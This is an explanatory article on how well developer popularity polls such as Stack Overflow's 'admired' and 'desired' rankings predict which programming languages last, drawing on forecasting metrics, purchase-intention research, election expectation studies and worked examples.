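# How well popularity polls of practitioners predict which technologies endure

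## What the polls ask and how a forecast is scored

A popularity poll of practitioners is a survey in which people who work with a technology, most often software developers, report which tools they use, like or want to use. Websites and software companies run such polls every year. Many readers use the results to decide what to learn or build on, which treats a report about the present as a forecast. A company choosing a programming language for a ten-year project, for example, wants to know whether the language will still have users when the project ends. Surveys of AI researchers raise a similar problem, since some record what researchers think of their methods and others record what they expect AI to do.

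The best-known developer poll comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which for years published a list of "most loved" languages. Rust, a language for fast and reliable software, has topped that list every year since 2015 (Matsakis, 2025, *What do people love about Rust?*), though few people used it for much of that time. In the 2018 survey, almost 80% of Rust's users wanted to keep using it, but Lawton cautioned in *Stack Overflow Survey Highlights Rust and Python's Popularity* that the figure reflected a relatively small user base.

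The percentage of people who want to keep working in a language is calculated among that language's own users, so a small language can rank above a much larger one. In the 2025 survey, 65.9% of Elixir's users wanted to keep working in it, against 46.8% of JavaScript's. But only 2.7% of respondents had done extensive work in Elixir, according to figures that the forum user juhalehtonen (2025) passed on, while Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) put JavaScript at 66%. Multiplying these percentages shows that about 1.8% of respondents wanted to stay with Elixir and about 31% with JavaScript, roughly seventeen times as many.

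### Four different questions

"Popular" can refer to the answer to any of four questions. *What do you use?* concerns the past year, and respondents can answer from memory. *Do you want to keep using it?* gets a judgment from people who have used the technology. *Do you plan to adopt it?* gets a stated intention, which is a person's report of what they will do. *What do you expect to spread?* gets a stated expectation, which is a person's view of what will happen in the world, regardless of what they want or plan. A programmer may use Java at work, want to stop using it, plan to learn Go and still expect Java to outlast Go.

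Stack Overflow (2025) asked respondents to mark, in a single grid, the languages they had done a lot of work in during the past twelve months and those they wanted to use in the next twelve. "Admired", the successor to "loved", is the share of a language's recent users who want to continue using it. "Desired" is the share of all respondents who want to work in the language next year. It records a wish, and someone whose employer runs on JavaScript will write JavaScript next year whether or not they tick the box. Elixir's "desired" figure was 5.8%, about twice its use, and JavaScript's was 33.5%, about half its use. Read as forecasts, these figures would mean that Elixir's use was about to double and that JavaScript would lose about half its developers within twelve months.

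Polls need to ask about plans separately from current use. The 2025 survey did this for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and 17.4% of respondents said they did not use agents but planned to. For AI tools in general, the published summary combined plans with use. Its headline reported that 84% of respondents were using AI tools, but the sentence beneath gave 84% as the share using or planning to use them. In the detailed answers, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools and another 5.3% planned to.

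Use and favourability can also move in opposite directions. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Over the same three surveys, the share with a favourable view of them fell from above 70% to 60%, so favourability alone would have wrongly suggested that use was falling.

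Other organisations ask a different mix of questions. The *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, had a sample of 24,534 developers, and JetBrains' *Tools and Trends* (2025) reports which languages they intend to adopt next. JetBrains also publishes a Language Promise Index, which combines steadiness of growth, momentum of adoption and loyalty of users to pick the languages most likely to expand over the coming year. JetBrains computes this forecast itself rather than asking respondents for one. The research firm Gartner sells the hype cycle, a chart based on its own analysts' judgement on which, as Gartner describes it, technologies pass from early publicity through disappointment to mainstream adoption. AI Impacts, a research group, polls people who publish at leading AI conferences about when they expect AI to reach particular milestones.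 The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, collects probabilities from subject experts and from superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

### When a technology counts as enduring

Technologies seldom disappear completely. COBOL dates from 1959, and the 2025 Stack Overflow survey still included enough COBOL users for the site to report that 28% of them wanted to keep using it. If survival alone counted as endurance, almost every forecast of endurance would come true. A testable definition is that a technology endures if its use in a stated population is above a stated level after a stated number of years.

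Take an invented language, Tern, which 6% of developers use when the pollsters first ask. Its use grows for a while and then declines.

| Years after the poll | Share using Tern | Above 1%? | Above 4%? | Above 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 5% | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | 2% | yes | no | no |

Tern passes in six of the nine cells and fails in the other three, so its admirers and critics can both cite accurate results unless the forecaster fixes the threshold and date before the outcome is known. A threshold below the starting share tests staying power, while one above it tests growth. Tern could lose a third of its users and still pass at 4%, but at 7% it would fail if it kept every user but gained none.

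Real rankings have the same problem. Slashdot's *Rust Leaves Top 10 in TIOBE Index, Making Room for Go* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Go displaced Rust from the top ten of the TIOBE index, a monthly ranking of languages based on search-engine results, and Dart pushed Julia out of the top twenty after one month there. A forecast that Julia would be in the top twenty that autumn would have been right in October and wrong in November, though the underlying numbers may have changed very little.

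The population surveyed matters as much. Suppose that after ten years 2% of all developers use Tern but 15% of those who program factory machines do. A survey that reaches mostly web developers would miss nearly all of the factory programmers who use it. Something like this affected the 2018 figures for Java. Lawton noted that Stack Overflow's users included many Android developers and fewer of the people who write Java for servers. JetBrains tries to correct for such gaps by weighting its answers for the estimated number of professional developers in each region, for employment status and for the languages people use. It also scales down the share of its own customers by a tenth, because they are more willing to fill in the form, but warns that some bias probably remains.

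The group of people who answer a poll can also change from one year to the next. More than 90,000 people answered the Stack Overflow survey in 2023 and more than 49,000 in 2025. Stack Overflow (2026) reports 30,903 responses for the latest edition. If the people who stopped answering differ from those who stayed, a language's share will change even if no developer switches languages.

Wording can do this too. Stack Overflow reported that trust in the output of AI tools rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. But respondents in 2025 used a scale from high trust to high distrust, while those in 2026 could choose statements such as trusting the output when they can easily verify it. Some of the increase may be real, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

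Measures of behaviour have this problem too, even though they don't rely on survey answers. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm whose language rankings draw on Stack Overflow activity, reports that the site has become less relevant as coding assistants have improved. When programmers ask an assistant instead, the number of Stack Overflow questions about a language can fall while its use holds steady.

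### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Most popularity polls produce an ordered list without probabilities, so the natural test is rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. If a poll ranks five languages 1 to 5, and their order by use five years later is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then four languages have moved by one place, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. With only five languages, a correlation that high occurs by chance fairly often.

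Researchers also report the share of variance explained. To calculate it, they add up the squared differences between each language's later use and the average. They then fit the straight line that best predicts later use from the poll result and add up the squared differences from that line. If the total drops from 100 to 75, the poll "explains" 25% of the variance. With one predictor, this share is the square of the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance unexplained.

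"Explain" has no causal meaning here and need not imply foresight. Stack Overflow's *Comparing tag trends with our Most Loved programming languages* (2023) used this measure to relate the 2022 "loved" percentages to the number of questions asked about each language in 2022. Because both quantities come from the same year, the result could show that they are correlated but not that one forecasts the other.

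When forecasters state probabilities, their calibration can also be checked. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the technologies they give a 70% chance of enduring should endure. Judging this takes many forecasts, because a single technology failing after a 70% forecast is very weak evidence of poor calibration. The average of many people's probabilities is often too close to 50%, so some researchers push it back towards 0% or 100%, a correction known as extremising.

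The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, where the outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, since (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

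Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who states 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.7 raises the expected score to 0.17, which is worse. Some forecasting tournaments use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen" and so doubles every score. On that scale, someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.5. Scores from two studies are comparable only if they are on the same scale and the questions were about equally hard.

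### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast can score well because the questions are easy. If 100 new languages appear and 10 endure by some agreed test, the base rate, or frequency of the outcome in the whole group, is 10%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the languages and gives each a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, far better than the 0.25 from giving each a probability of 0.5. But that forecast is useless for choosing among the languages. If a second forecaster used poll results and scored 0.06 on the same languages, the error would be a third lower than the first forecaster's, and that reduction is a fair measure of what the polls contributed.

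The base rate depends on the group, though. Languages already included in a large survey surely last more often than languages in general, and a forecaster can make almost any record look impressive by choosing the wrong comparison.

For quantities measured every year, the minimum standard is the persistence forecast, which assumes that next year's figure will equal this year's. It takes no skill but is often hard to beat. Elixir's share of use went from 2.1% in 2024 to 2.7% in 2025, so persistence missed by 0.6 of a percentage point. It missed by 7 points for Python and by 17 for AI tools, where it would have predicted 62% for 2025 against an actual 79%. Simple extrapolation, which assumes the last change will repeat, would have predicted 80% for AI tools. But it then gives 96% for 2026 and an impossible 113% for 2027, because it ignores that growth has to slow as use approaches 100%.

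Persistence matters especially for polls of what people use, because a language in wide use today will probably be in wide use in five years. A high rank correlation between current use and use five years later may reflect only that. A harder test is whether a forecast based on current use and another answer, such as the "admired" percentage, has a smaller error than one based on current use alone. A poll of which languages people like can correlate quite well with later use and still fail this test if those languages were already widely used.

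### Why memory misleads

Programmers' recollections are a poor substitute for this kind of scoring because of survivorship bias: people remember the technologies that lasted more readily than those that vanished. Suppose the trade press promoted 100 technologies in 2010 and 20 of them endured. A programmer might recall 18 of those 20, having used several of them last week, but only 8 of the 80 that vanished. Of the 26 technologies the programmer remembers, 69% lasted, compared with 20% of all those promoted, so the programmer would wrongly conclude that hype is a decent guide to what endures.

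The remedy is to take the list as it stood in 2010 and follow every name on it, including the obscure ones. This is difficult with survey data because pollsters revise their lists. Gleam, another small language, joined Stack Overflow's list only in 2025, and a technology that is dropped from a list has no later figure, when a researcher would want a low one. Comparing only the names that appear in both an early and a late edition therefore leaves out many of the failures.

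The "admired" percentage has a version of this bias, since it covers only people who used the language in the past year. If 1,000 developers try a language and 700 give it up within months, those 700 no longer count as users in the following year's survey. If 210 of the remaining 300 want to continue, the language has an admiration score of 70%, close to the top of the 2025 table, even though most people who tried it gave it up.

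## Why liking a technology differs from expecting it to spread

The "admired" percentage leaves out people who gave a language up and people who never tried it. A language can gain users only from those two groups. Suppose 1,000 developers use a language called Larch and 87% are satisfied, while 50,000 use Basalt and 60% are satisfied. A ranking by admiration would put Larch well above Basalt, just as the 2025 survey put Elixir above JavaScript.

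Next year's number of users is this year's, minus those who leave, plus those who join. Satisfaction mostly affects how many leave. The table assumes that there are 200,000 developers in total, that all satisfied users stay, and that all dissatisfied users leave.

| Language | Users now | Users who stay | Share of non-users who join | Newcomers | Users next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 1,000 | 870 | 0.05% | 100 | 970 |
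| Larch | 1,000 | 870 | 0.5% | 995 | 1,865 |
| Basalt | 50,000 | 30,000 | 10% | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Basalt | 50,000 | 30,000 | 15% | 22,500 | 52,500 |

Larch's user base shrinks slightly if one in 2,000 non-users adopts it and nearly doubles if one in 200 does. Its score is 87% in both cases, so readers can't use the score to predict which will happen.

The table probably overstates how many users Basalt will lose. Many of its 20,000 unhappy users write it because their employer does, and they will keep writing it. If only one in ten leaves, Basalt loses 2,000 people and can replace them by attracting 1.3% of non-users, rather than the 13% it would need if all 20,000 left, as the table assumes.

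The two groups also came to their languages differently. Hardly anyone has to use Larch, so its users mostly sought it out and put up with its gaps. Their opinion is weak evidence of what the other 199,000 developers would think of it. If Larch became standard among employers, its score would probably fall as reluctant users arrived, much as favourable views of AI tools fell while their use rose.

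Approval and use also differed on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *On GitHub's Programming Languages* (Sanatinia and Noubir, 2016) used data on around 16 million repositories up to the end of 2014 to rank languages by stars, which work like "likes", and by commits, which are saved changes to code. Ruby came second by stars and seventh by commits, while C came eighth by stars and first by commits. Across the ten most-starred languages, the rank correlation between the two orders works out at 0.006, or practically zero. Picking the ten by their stars lowers that figure, and the correlation over all 220 or so languages would surely be higher. Still, anyone can give a star, even without using the language, so polling non-users as well as users doesn't make approval a measure of use.

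### From intention to purchase

Asking people what they plan to do gets closer to behaviour than asking what they like, and marketing researchers have studied how well stated plans predict purchases for over sixty years. They typically ask how likely a person is to buy a product within some number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Morwitz (2012) reviewed this research in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* and concluded that intentions correlate with later sales but predict them imperfectly. Plans to buy a car can fall through when people lose their jobs, a car maker delays a launch, or interest rates rise. Some people with no plan to buy a car also buy one because their old one breaks down, though this happens less often than a plan falling through.

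Developers' plans to adopt a technology can correlate with adoption and still forecast it poorly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers plan to adopt a language this year, and 20 of them do. Of the other 950, 19 also adopt it, perhaps after changing jobs. The planners are twenty times as likely to adopt it as everyone else, and the correlation between planning and adopting is 0.43. Yet almost half of the 39 adopters had not planned to, and a forecaster who counted each plan as an adoption would have predicted 50.

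In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (working paper 1997, journal version 2007), Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that intentions correlate more strongly with purchases for existing products than for new ones, over short horizons than over long ones, and for specific products than for general categories. Developer polls meet the condition of specificity, since they name each language. But readers tend to consult them about new languages and about periods of several years, when intentions are least predictive.

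In a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Alexander (2008) ran three field studies comparing really new products with improved versions of existing ones. Consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy the really new products and were less likely to follow through on them, and the gap in follow-through grew with time. This suggests discounting poll respondents' plans to adopt a language more heavily when it works unlike its predecessors than when it is an ordinary upgrade.

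The link between stated intention and buying also depends on the type of purchase. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found that purchases of durable goods rose in a straight line with stated intention. For branded packaged goods, the relation changed at a threshold on the intention scale. Choosing a language for a large project is presumably more like buying a car than buying soap, because people do it rarely and live with the result for years. That would be mildly encouraging for polls that ask about plans.

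Stated plans can also predict sales better than a simple baseline. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that forecasts based on purchase intentions were more accurate than extrapolations of past sales in four data sets. Averaging several forecasting methods with equal weights reduced errors to about a third below those of extrapolation. These findings contradicted an earlier study, and they provide little evidence about new products because all the products were already on sale. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, warn that intentions contain systematic biases and change after people report them. Forecasters therefore have to adjust the raw answers, which requires a record of how well earlier answers matched behavior. Stack Overflow's "desired" question records wishes rather than plans,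 so its answers would presumably need even more adjustment.

### Asking people what others will do

The strongest evidence for asking about expectations comes from elections. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asked the same people, usually about a month before a presidential election, whom they would vote for and which candidate they thought would carry their state. Because the sample, date and interviewers were the same for both questions, this design rules out most rival explanations for any difference in their accuracy.

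The data covered 345 state races in ten election years between 1952 and 2008, with 13,208 respondents. The candidate most respondents expected to win won 279 races (80.9%), while the candidate most intended to vote for won 239 (69.3%). The expected winner and the intended choice differed in just over a fifth of the races, and the expected winner won about three-quarters of those. After Rothschild and Wolfers corrected both questions for sampling error, forecasts of vote share missed by an average of 4.2 percentage points using expectations and 5.6 using intentions. When they tested the method on 2008 using only earlier years to set it up, expectations again did better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

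Rothschild and Wolfers argue that a respondent who names a likely winner also reports on friends, relatives and colleagues. In a close race, a random poll of *m* voters has a standard error of 0.5/√*m*. They estimated that one person's private impression of the vote share was typically off by 15 points, which is the standard error of a poll of about 11 people. Friends tend to vote alike, so each adds less information than a random stranger would, and allowing for this raised the estimate to about 20 people. The average state sample had 38 respondents. If each brought in the equivalent of 11 voters, the sample would hold as much information as a poll of about 420. The real gain is smaller, because a person who names a winner does not report how close the race looks.

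Asking people what they expect, rather than what they prefer, also makes an unrepresentative sample less damaging. A poll of Democrats can't show how the whole electorate will vote, but Democrats know some Republicans and can take them into account when predicting the winner. Rothschild and Wolfers got accurate forecasts even from samples in which everyone supported the same candidate. Developer polls sample whoever chooses to respond, so expectation questions would be valuable there if they worked the same way for technologies.

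Time before the election matters a great deal, however. Rothschild and Wolfers also gathered polls from several countries that had asked both questions:

| Time before the election | Polls | Expected winner won | Intended winner won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | 338 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| 90 to 180 days | 91 | 73.6% | 56.0% |
| More than 180 days | 205 | 47.8% | 62.9% |

More than six months ahead, expectations predicted winners less accurately than intentions did, and Rothschild and Wolfers could not fully explain why. Much of the reversal comes from 86 polls about just two Australian elections, in which the expected winner won only 24% of the time. Without those polls, expectations were right roughly 65% of the time and intentions 60%, so expectations seem to have kept a smaller lead. Both figures are still poor, and six months is short compared with how long programming languages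 stay in use.

People's preferences also affect their expectations. In the state races, 70.9% of respondents expected their own candidate to win. Psychologists have usually attributed this to wishful thinking, or to a bandwagon effect in which people come to support whoever looks likely to win. Rothschild and Wolfers pointed out that some of it is reasonable inference, because a person's own vote is part of their evidence. In a dead heat, if each respondent drew on 11 votes including their own, 62.6% would expect their own side to win for that reason alone. Their fuller model explains about half of the gap in expectations between the two parties' supporters. Similarly, an admirer of Larch who works among other admirers will probably overrate its chances even without wishful thinking.

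Whether asking people what they expect would work for technologies depends on how much each respondent knows that the others don't. Rothschild and Wolfers found that voters' expectations drew mostly on private information and very little on shared sources, and that the question works best when people have varied social circles. Programmers read many of the same news sites and published polls, and often work with people who use the same tools, so many of their answers might rest on the same article. Specialists can also misjudge opinion in their own field, as AI researchers have when guessing their colleagues' views.

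### What developers choose when they have to choose

Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, found little overlap between the qualities that make a language enjoyable and those that decide which language a project uses. This suggests that liking a language does not necessarily lead people to choose it. Their data came from a website where more than 13,000 visitors had ranked languages they knew against statements such as "I enjoy using this language". Across languages, enjoyment had a correlation of 0.76 with expressiveness and 0.73 with elegant code, but only 0.10 with good third-party libraries, which are packages of ready-made code.

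But developers cared most about libraries when they had a project to build. In a separate survey, 1,679 people rated how strongly 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project. More than 60% said open-source libraries had a medium or strong influence, the highest share for any factor. The rest of the top five concerned existing code and people's experience with the language. Simplicity came last, at about 25%. Asking about a real project discourages people from describing the choice they would make in an ideal world. The respondents were still volunteers, mostly readers of technology news who were curious about programming languages, so any bias was probably toward overrating a language's design.

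Meyerovich and Rabkin also studied behaviour, using records of more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, the main site for open-source code for most of 2000–2010. A model based only on how popular each language was and what the developer had used before predicted over 75% of choices, without any information about what anyone liked. This is a hard baseline for polls to beat, but like any forecast that assumes existing patterns will continue, it will miss the rare newcomer that breaks through, which is often the case a reader cares about.

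*Network effects* and *switching costs* explain much of why people may like a technology without expecting it to spread. A technology has network effects when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Each new user of a programming language, for example, may write a library, answer questions online or become available for hire. Switching costs are the time and money needed to move to something else, such as the time spent rewriting code and retraining staff. Suppose ten developers would each save five hours a month in a new language, but rewriting their system would take 3,000 hours. Together they would save 600 hours a year, so they would need five years to break even. All ten could say in a poll that they prefer the new language and still be right to keep using the old one.

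Rust is well loved, but it can be hard to fit into existing systems. For *Identifying Barriers to Adoption for Rust through Online Discourse*, Zeng and Crichton (2019) read 50 popular posts about Rust and the discussions beneath them. Only one post directly described fitting Rust into an existing system, and most accounts of using it concerned new projects or complete rewrites. When Facebook rewrote a version-control tool in Rust, its engineers could not at first use outside Rust packages because the company's build system did not fit with Rust's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 50 posts were hand-picked and people may have been mixing Rust into older systems without writing about it.

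Network effects can be measured more directly when two technologies do the same job. In *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers*, Ma, Mockus and colleagues (2019) studied about 7,000 projects in R, a statistics language, that had each adopted either data.table, known for speed, or a rival group of packages called tidy to handle tables of data. For each project, they reconstructed what its developers could have seen before choosing, then estimated how each factor changed the odds of picking one tool over the other.

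Projects tended to pick the tool that more projects already used. With everything else at its typical value, adding 1,870 earlier users of data.table raised a project's chance of choosing it over tidy from 58% to 65%. Projects already using packages built on tidy were more likely to pick tidy (54% against 42%), and so were those whose authors had worked with tidy's developers (49% against 42%). Projects containing C code, a sign that speed was important, chose data.table 73% of the time, against 58% for the rest. The share of a tool's reported problems that remained unsolved made no detectable difference.

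The largest effect was a jump from 58% to 87% that went with six more highly rated questions about data.table on the question site Stack Exchange. Six questions seem unlikely to have caused that. Such counts only rise over the years, and tidy was newer and spreading, so the count may partly reflect the date. Ma and colleagues predicted the right tool 70% of the time, while always guessing data.table would have been right about 57% of the time. They tested the model on randomly chosen projects from the same years, so the result shows what went along with adoption, not that anyone could have forecast it.

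The people who answer a poll often don't decide which technology their team uses. In the survey by Meyerovich and Rabkin, 80% of the answers described a project at work, and people in companies with more than 100 employees gave more weight to existing code and to what the group already knew. If eight of the ten developers on a team say they want Rust, the poll counts all eight, but the team makes one decision, and a manager may base it on hiring and maintenance. If that manager picks Java, a poll of current use will count all ten developers as Java users. That count gives an accurate picture of what will last, for reasons unrelated to what the developers think of Java.

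Even a decision-maker who would gain from a new language may not realize it. Meyerovich and Rabkin argue in *Socio-PLT* (2012) that many language features bring benefits that programmers cannot directly or immediately observe. Users who have had those benefits may report high satisfaction for good reasons, but non-users may not be convinced.

### The case for listening to enthusiasts

Admiration may still help a technology spread. People who like a language enough to work on it unpaid usually write the libraries that attract other users. On this view, the admiration of a small group is an early stage of adoption, and a poll that measures it will show growth before any count of users does. The link between tidy's adoption and its developers' collaborators fits the idea that people pass on their enthusiasm. Ma and colleagues found no such link for data.table, so the pattern doesn't seem to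 be general.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on the number of enthusiasts as much as on the percentage. If one satisfied user in a hundred writes a library, Larch gets about nine libraries and Basalt gets 300. Even if Larch's satisfied users were ten times as likely to write one, Larch would have fewer than a third as many. The argument is strongest for a small language that needs only a few good libraries to serve a narrow purpose well. Meyerovich and Rabkin found that less popular languages tend to be used in niches, and a language can last in a niche for decades without spreading.

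Publishing a poll may also help the technologies it ranks highly to spread. A developer who reads that Rust is the most admired language may try it, a library author may decide to support it, and a manager may find it easier to justify using it. Vendors can adjust their plans and marketing to Gartner's chart. Even answering a poll may have an effect, since Morwitz lists measuring an intention among the factors that change how closely purchases follow it. If these effects are large, a poll could have a good record of prediction even if its respondents had no foresight.

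A poll that predicts well because it influences its readers will lose its accuracy when people stop reading it, whereas one that picks up real information should stay accurate. Until the audience changes, the difference may not matter to a company choosing a language, because the company cares whether the language will last and not why.

The timing of a language's growth can help show whether a poll influences adoption or reflects it. If growth speeds up only after each year's results come out, influence is the likelier explanation. If growth was under way before publication, the poll was measuring an existing trend. Comparing languages with nearly equal scores is another way to tell. When Go replaced Rust in the top ten of the TIOBE index, their scores may have been almost equal, but only Go appeared in the headline list. If languages that just make such lists go on to gain more users than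 languages that just miss them, the extra users came from the publicity, because the underlying popularity was nearly the same.

An experiment would more cleanly separate a poll's ability to predict growth from its influence on growth. A pollster could collect answers about 40 small languages, publish the results for 20 chosen at random and hold back the rest for two years. If the scores predicted growth equally well in both groups, that would show the poll could predict growth without causing it. If the published languages with high scores grew faster than the unpublished ones with the same scores, the difference would measure the poll's influence. A company that runs the survey partly for publicity may be unwilling to withhold half of the results.

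## Developer surveys checked against later use

Stack Overflow and JetBrains have both surveyed developers for long enough to compare early answers with later use. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey was its sixteenth. JetBrains began in 2017 and invited developers to its tenth survey in *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2026* (2026), but its newest published results come from spring 2025. The comparison is difficult because a language's share can move by several points when a different mix of people answers.

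### Who answers

Stack Overflow relies on volunteers for its survey, and in 2026 it collected their answers over seven weeks, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026). Most respondents probably already know the site well. In the 2024 survey, 76% of the 65,437 respondents had a Stack Overflow account, according to database consultant Brent Ozar's *Thoughts About Stack Overflow’s Annual Developer Survey*.

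Volunteers can also organise to raise a technology's ranking. In *Stack Overflow 2026 Developer Survey is live* (2026), a member of the Rust users' forum urged others to answer so that Rust would stay at the top of the "most loved" list, and said the visibility had helped Rust's adoption. One person replied that they disliked the questions but were answering for the sake of the Rust community. Another respondent said they would never take the survey again because so much of it was about AI.

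Even a small campaign like this can change the results. Suppose 20,000 people answer the question about languages, 3,000 of them use Rust, and 2,160 of those (72%) want to continue. If the campaign brings in 300 more Rust users who all want to continue, Rust's admiration score rises to 74.5% and its share of use goes from 15% to 16.3%, although nobody has started using Rust.

Stack Overflow doesn't appear to correct for any of this. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 8,516 of the 18,876 people who answered a question about job satisfaction gave the most common answer, and the published figure is 45.1%, the unweighted share. The mix of countries isn't adjusted either. In 2025, Germany supplied 8.6% of respondents and India 7.2%, though India almost certainly has several times as many developers.

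JetBrains does much more to adjust its sample. For the 2025 survey, JetBrains advertised on Google, Reddit, Chinese sites such as Zhihu and several social networks, and also used its own mailing and social media channels. It threw out suspicious forms using 34 criteria, such as an 18-year-old with more than 16 years of professional experience. It then weighted the remaining answers in three stages:

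1. JetBrains took only the people who came through outside advertisements and referrals, and scaled each of 19 regions to its estimated number of professional developers.
2. It set students and unemployed people to 17% of respondents in every country, because it had no better estimate.
3. It calculated each language's share from this outside group, added the people recruited through its own channels and through advertisements aimed at users of particular languages, and chose a weight for each person so that the combined sample reproduced those shares.

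Many sets of weights would satisfy the third stage, and JetBrains picks the set with the smallest variance, which makes it harder for a few heavily weighted people to dominate a result. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 900 people have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 10, the sum is 1,900 and the sum of squares is 10,900, so the effective sample size is about 331 rather than 1,000.

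The third stage also makes JetBrains' figures for language use depend on the outside group. The other respondents add detail on further questions but can't change the estimate of how many people use Python, because JetBrains has already set it.

Changes in the sample have shifted JetBrains' survey results more than once. *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2021* (2021) covered more countries than before, and PHP's share was 3 points higher in the new regions than in the original ones. *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2022* (2022) reported that the 2021 survey had also attracted too many users of PHP and of Laravel, a PHP toolkit. In 2025, Java and Kotlin gained share, and JetBrains attributed most of the gain to a shift in the sample. A forecast that a language will grow by two or three points is therefore almost impossible to check against one later edition.

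### What each percentage counts

Stack Overflow's "admired" means the same as its older "loved", but "desired" is broader than the older "wanted". "Wanted" counted only people who hoped to use a language but weren't yet using it, according to the news site Fudzilla's account of the 2022 results. "Desired" also counts current users who want to keep using it.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents use Python. If 240 of them want to continue and 150 of the other 600 want to start, the older "wanted" measure counts 150 people and the newer "desired" measure counts 390. "Wanted" is more useful for forecasting because it counts only possible newcomers, while "desired" mostly follows the number of existing users. In 2022, Rust and Python tied as the most wanted language. In the 2023 "desired" figures, which the Dutch internet registry SIDN reproduced in *Programming, scripting, and markup languages*,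 Python had 39.8% and Rust 30.6%. Because the measure changed, these figures don't show that Rust lost its appeal in a year.

JetBrains asks developers whether they plan to adopt or migrate to other languages in the next 12 months. *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (JetBrains, 2025) reports that 11% named Go, 10% Rust, 7% Python, and 6% each Kotlin and TypeScript. The question doesn't distinguish between adding a language and switching to it. Someone who adds Rust to their C++ work and someone who abandons C++ for Rust both count toward Rust's share, but only the second stops using C++.

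### Stack Overflow's own regression

In January 2023, an analyst at Stack Overflow tried to find out whether the survey's rankings matched activity on the website. The outcome was each language's rank by the number of questions people posted about it in 2022. The analyst fitted three regressions, which are equations that predict one quantity from others:

| What the regression used | Variation in question rank explained | Equivalent correlation |
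|---|---|---|
| "Most loved" percentage, 2022 | 7% | 0.26 |
| Share of people learning to code who used the language, 2022 | 67% | 0.82 |
| Both, plus trends in Google searches for tutorials and in GitHub contributions | 75% | 0.87 |

The link with "most loved" was even weaker in the other two years of data, 2020 and 2021, at under 7%. The analyst sensibly suggested that people post questions when they are stuck, and that a language that often leaves people stuck may be less loved.

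The jump to 67% probably occurred because learners use Stack Overflow, so languages with many learners produce many questions there. Both numbers measure how many people were working with a language in 2022.

Some of the last increase, from 67% to 75%, would be expected by chance, because adding even a random variable to a regression raises the share of variation it explains. With about 40 languages, three columns of random numbers would on average raise 67% to between 69% and 70%. The three real variables added perhaps five points more than that, and the "most loved" percentage was one of the weaker contributors.

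None of this tests whether "loved" languages endure. A test would have to measure their use in a later year, such as 2025 or 2026.

### Well-liked languages that stayed small

The five most loved languages of 2022 were Rust, Elixir, Clojure, TypeScript and Julia. The table shows their results in later editions. The 2023 figures come from SIDN's copy and the 2025 figures from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

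| Language | Share of learners using it, 2022 | Admired, 2023 | Desired, 2023 | Admired, 2025 | Desired, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 7.1% | 84.7% | 30.6% | 72.4% | 29.2% |
| Elixir | under 1% | 73.1% | 4.5% | 65.9% | 5.8% |
| Clojure | under 1% | 68.5% | 2.2% | not listed | not listed |
| TypeScript | 15.1% | 71.7% | 36.9% | 58.0% | 31.9% |
| Julia | 1.2% | 62.8% | 2.5% | not listed | not listed |

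The admiration scores for 2023 lie between 63% and 85% and do not separate the two languages that spread widely from the three that did not. Elixir scored higher than TypeScript. The other two measures clearly separate the groups. Rust and TypeScript had at least six times as many learners as Julia, and about seven times as many people wanted to use them as wanted to use Elixir. A reader in 2022 or 2023 could have sorted these five languages correctly by using those two measures and ignoring the admiration scores that made the languages famous.

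Whether admiration was a good predictor for Elixir depends on the threshold for success. In 2025, 2.7% of respondents used Elixir, up from a year earlier, so its users' loyalty was a fair sign that it would last at that size. Its 73% admiration score did not mean that it was about to become a mainstream language.

Clojure and Julia, two of the five most loved languages, do not appear in the 2025 table, so they have no later score. Clojure is a dialect of Lisp, and some of its users may have ticked "Lisp", which the 2025 list does include. Comparing only the languages on both lists would make "most loved" look like a much better predictor than it was, with two successes out of three instead of two out of five.

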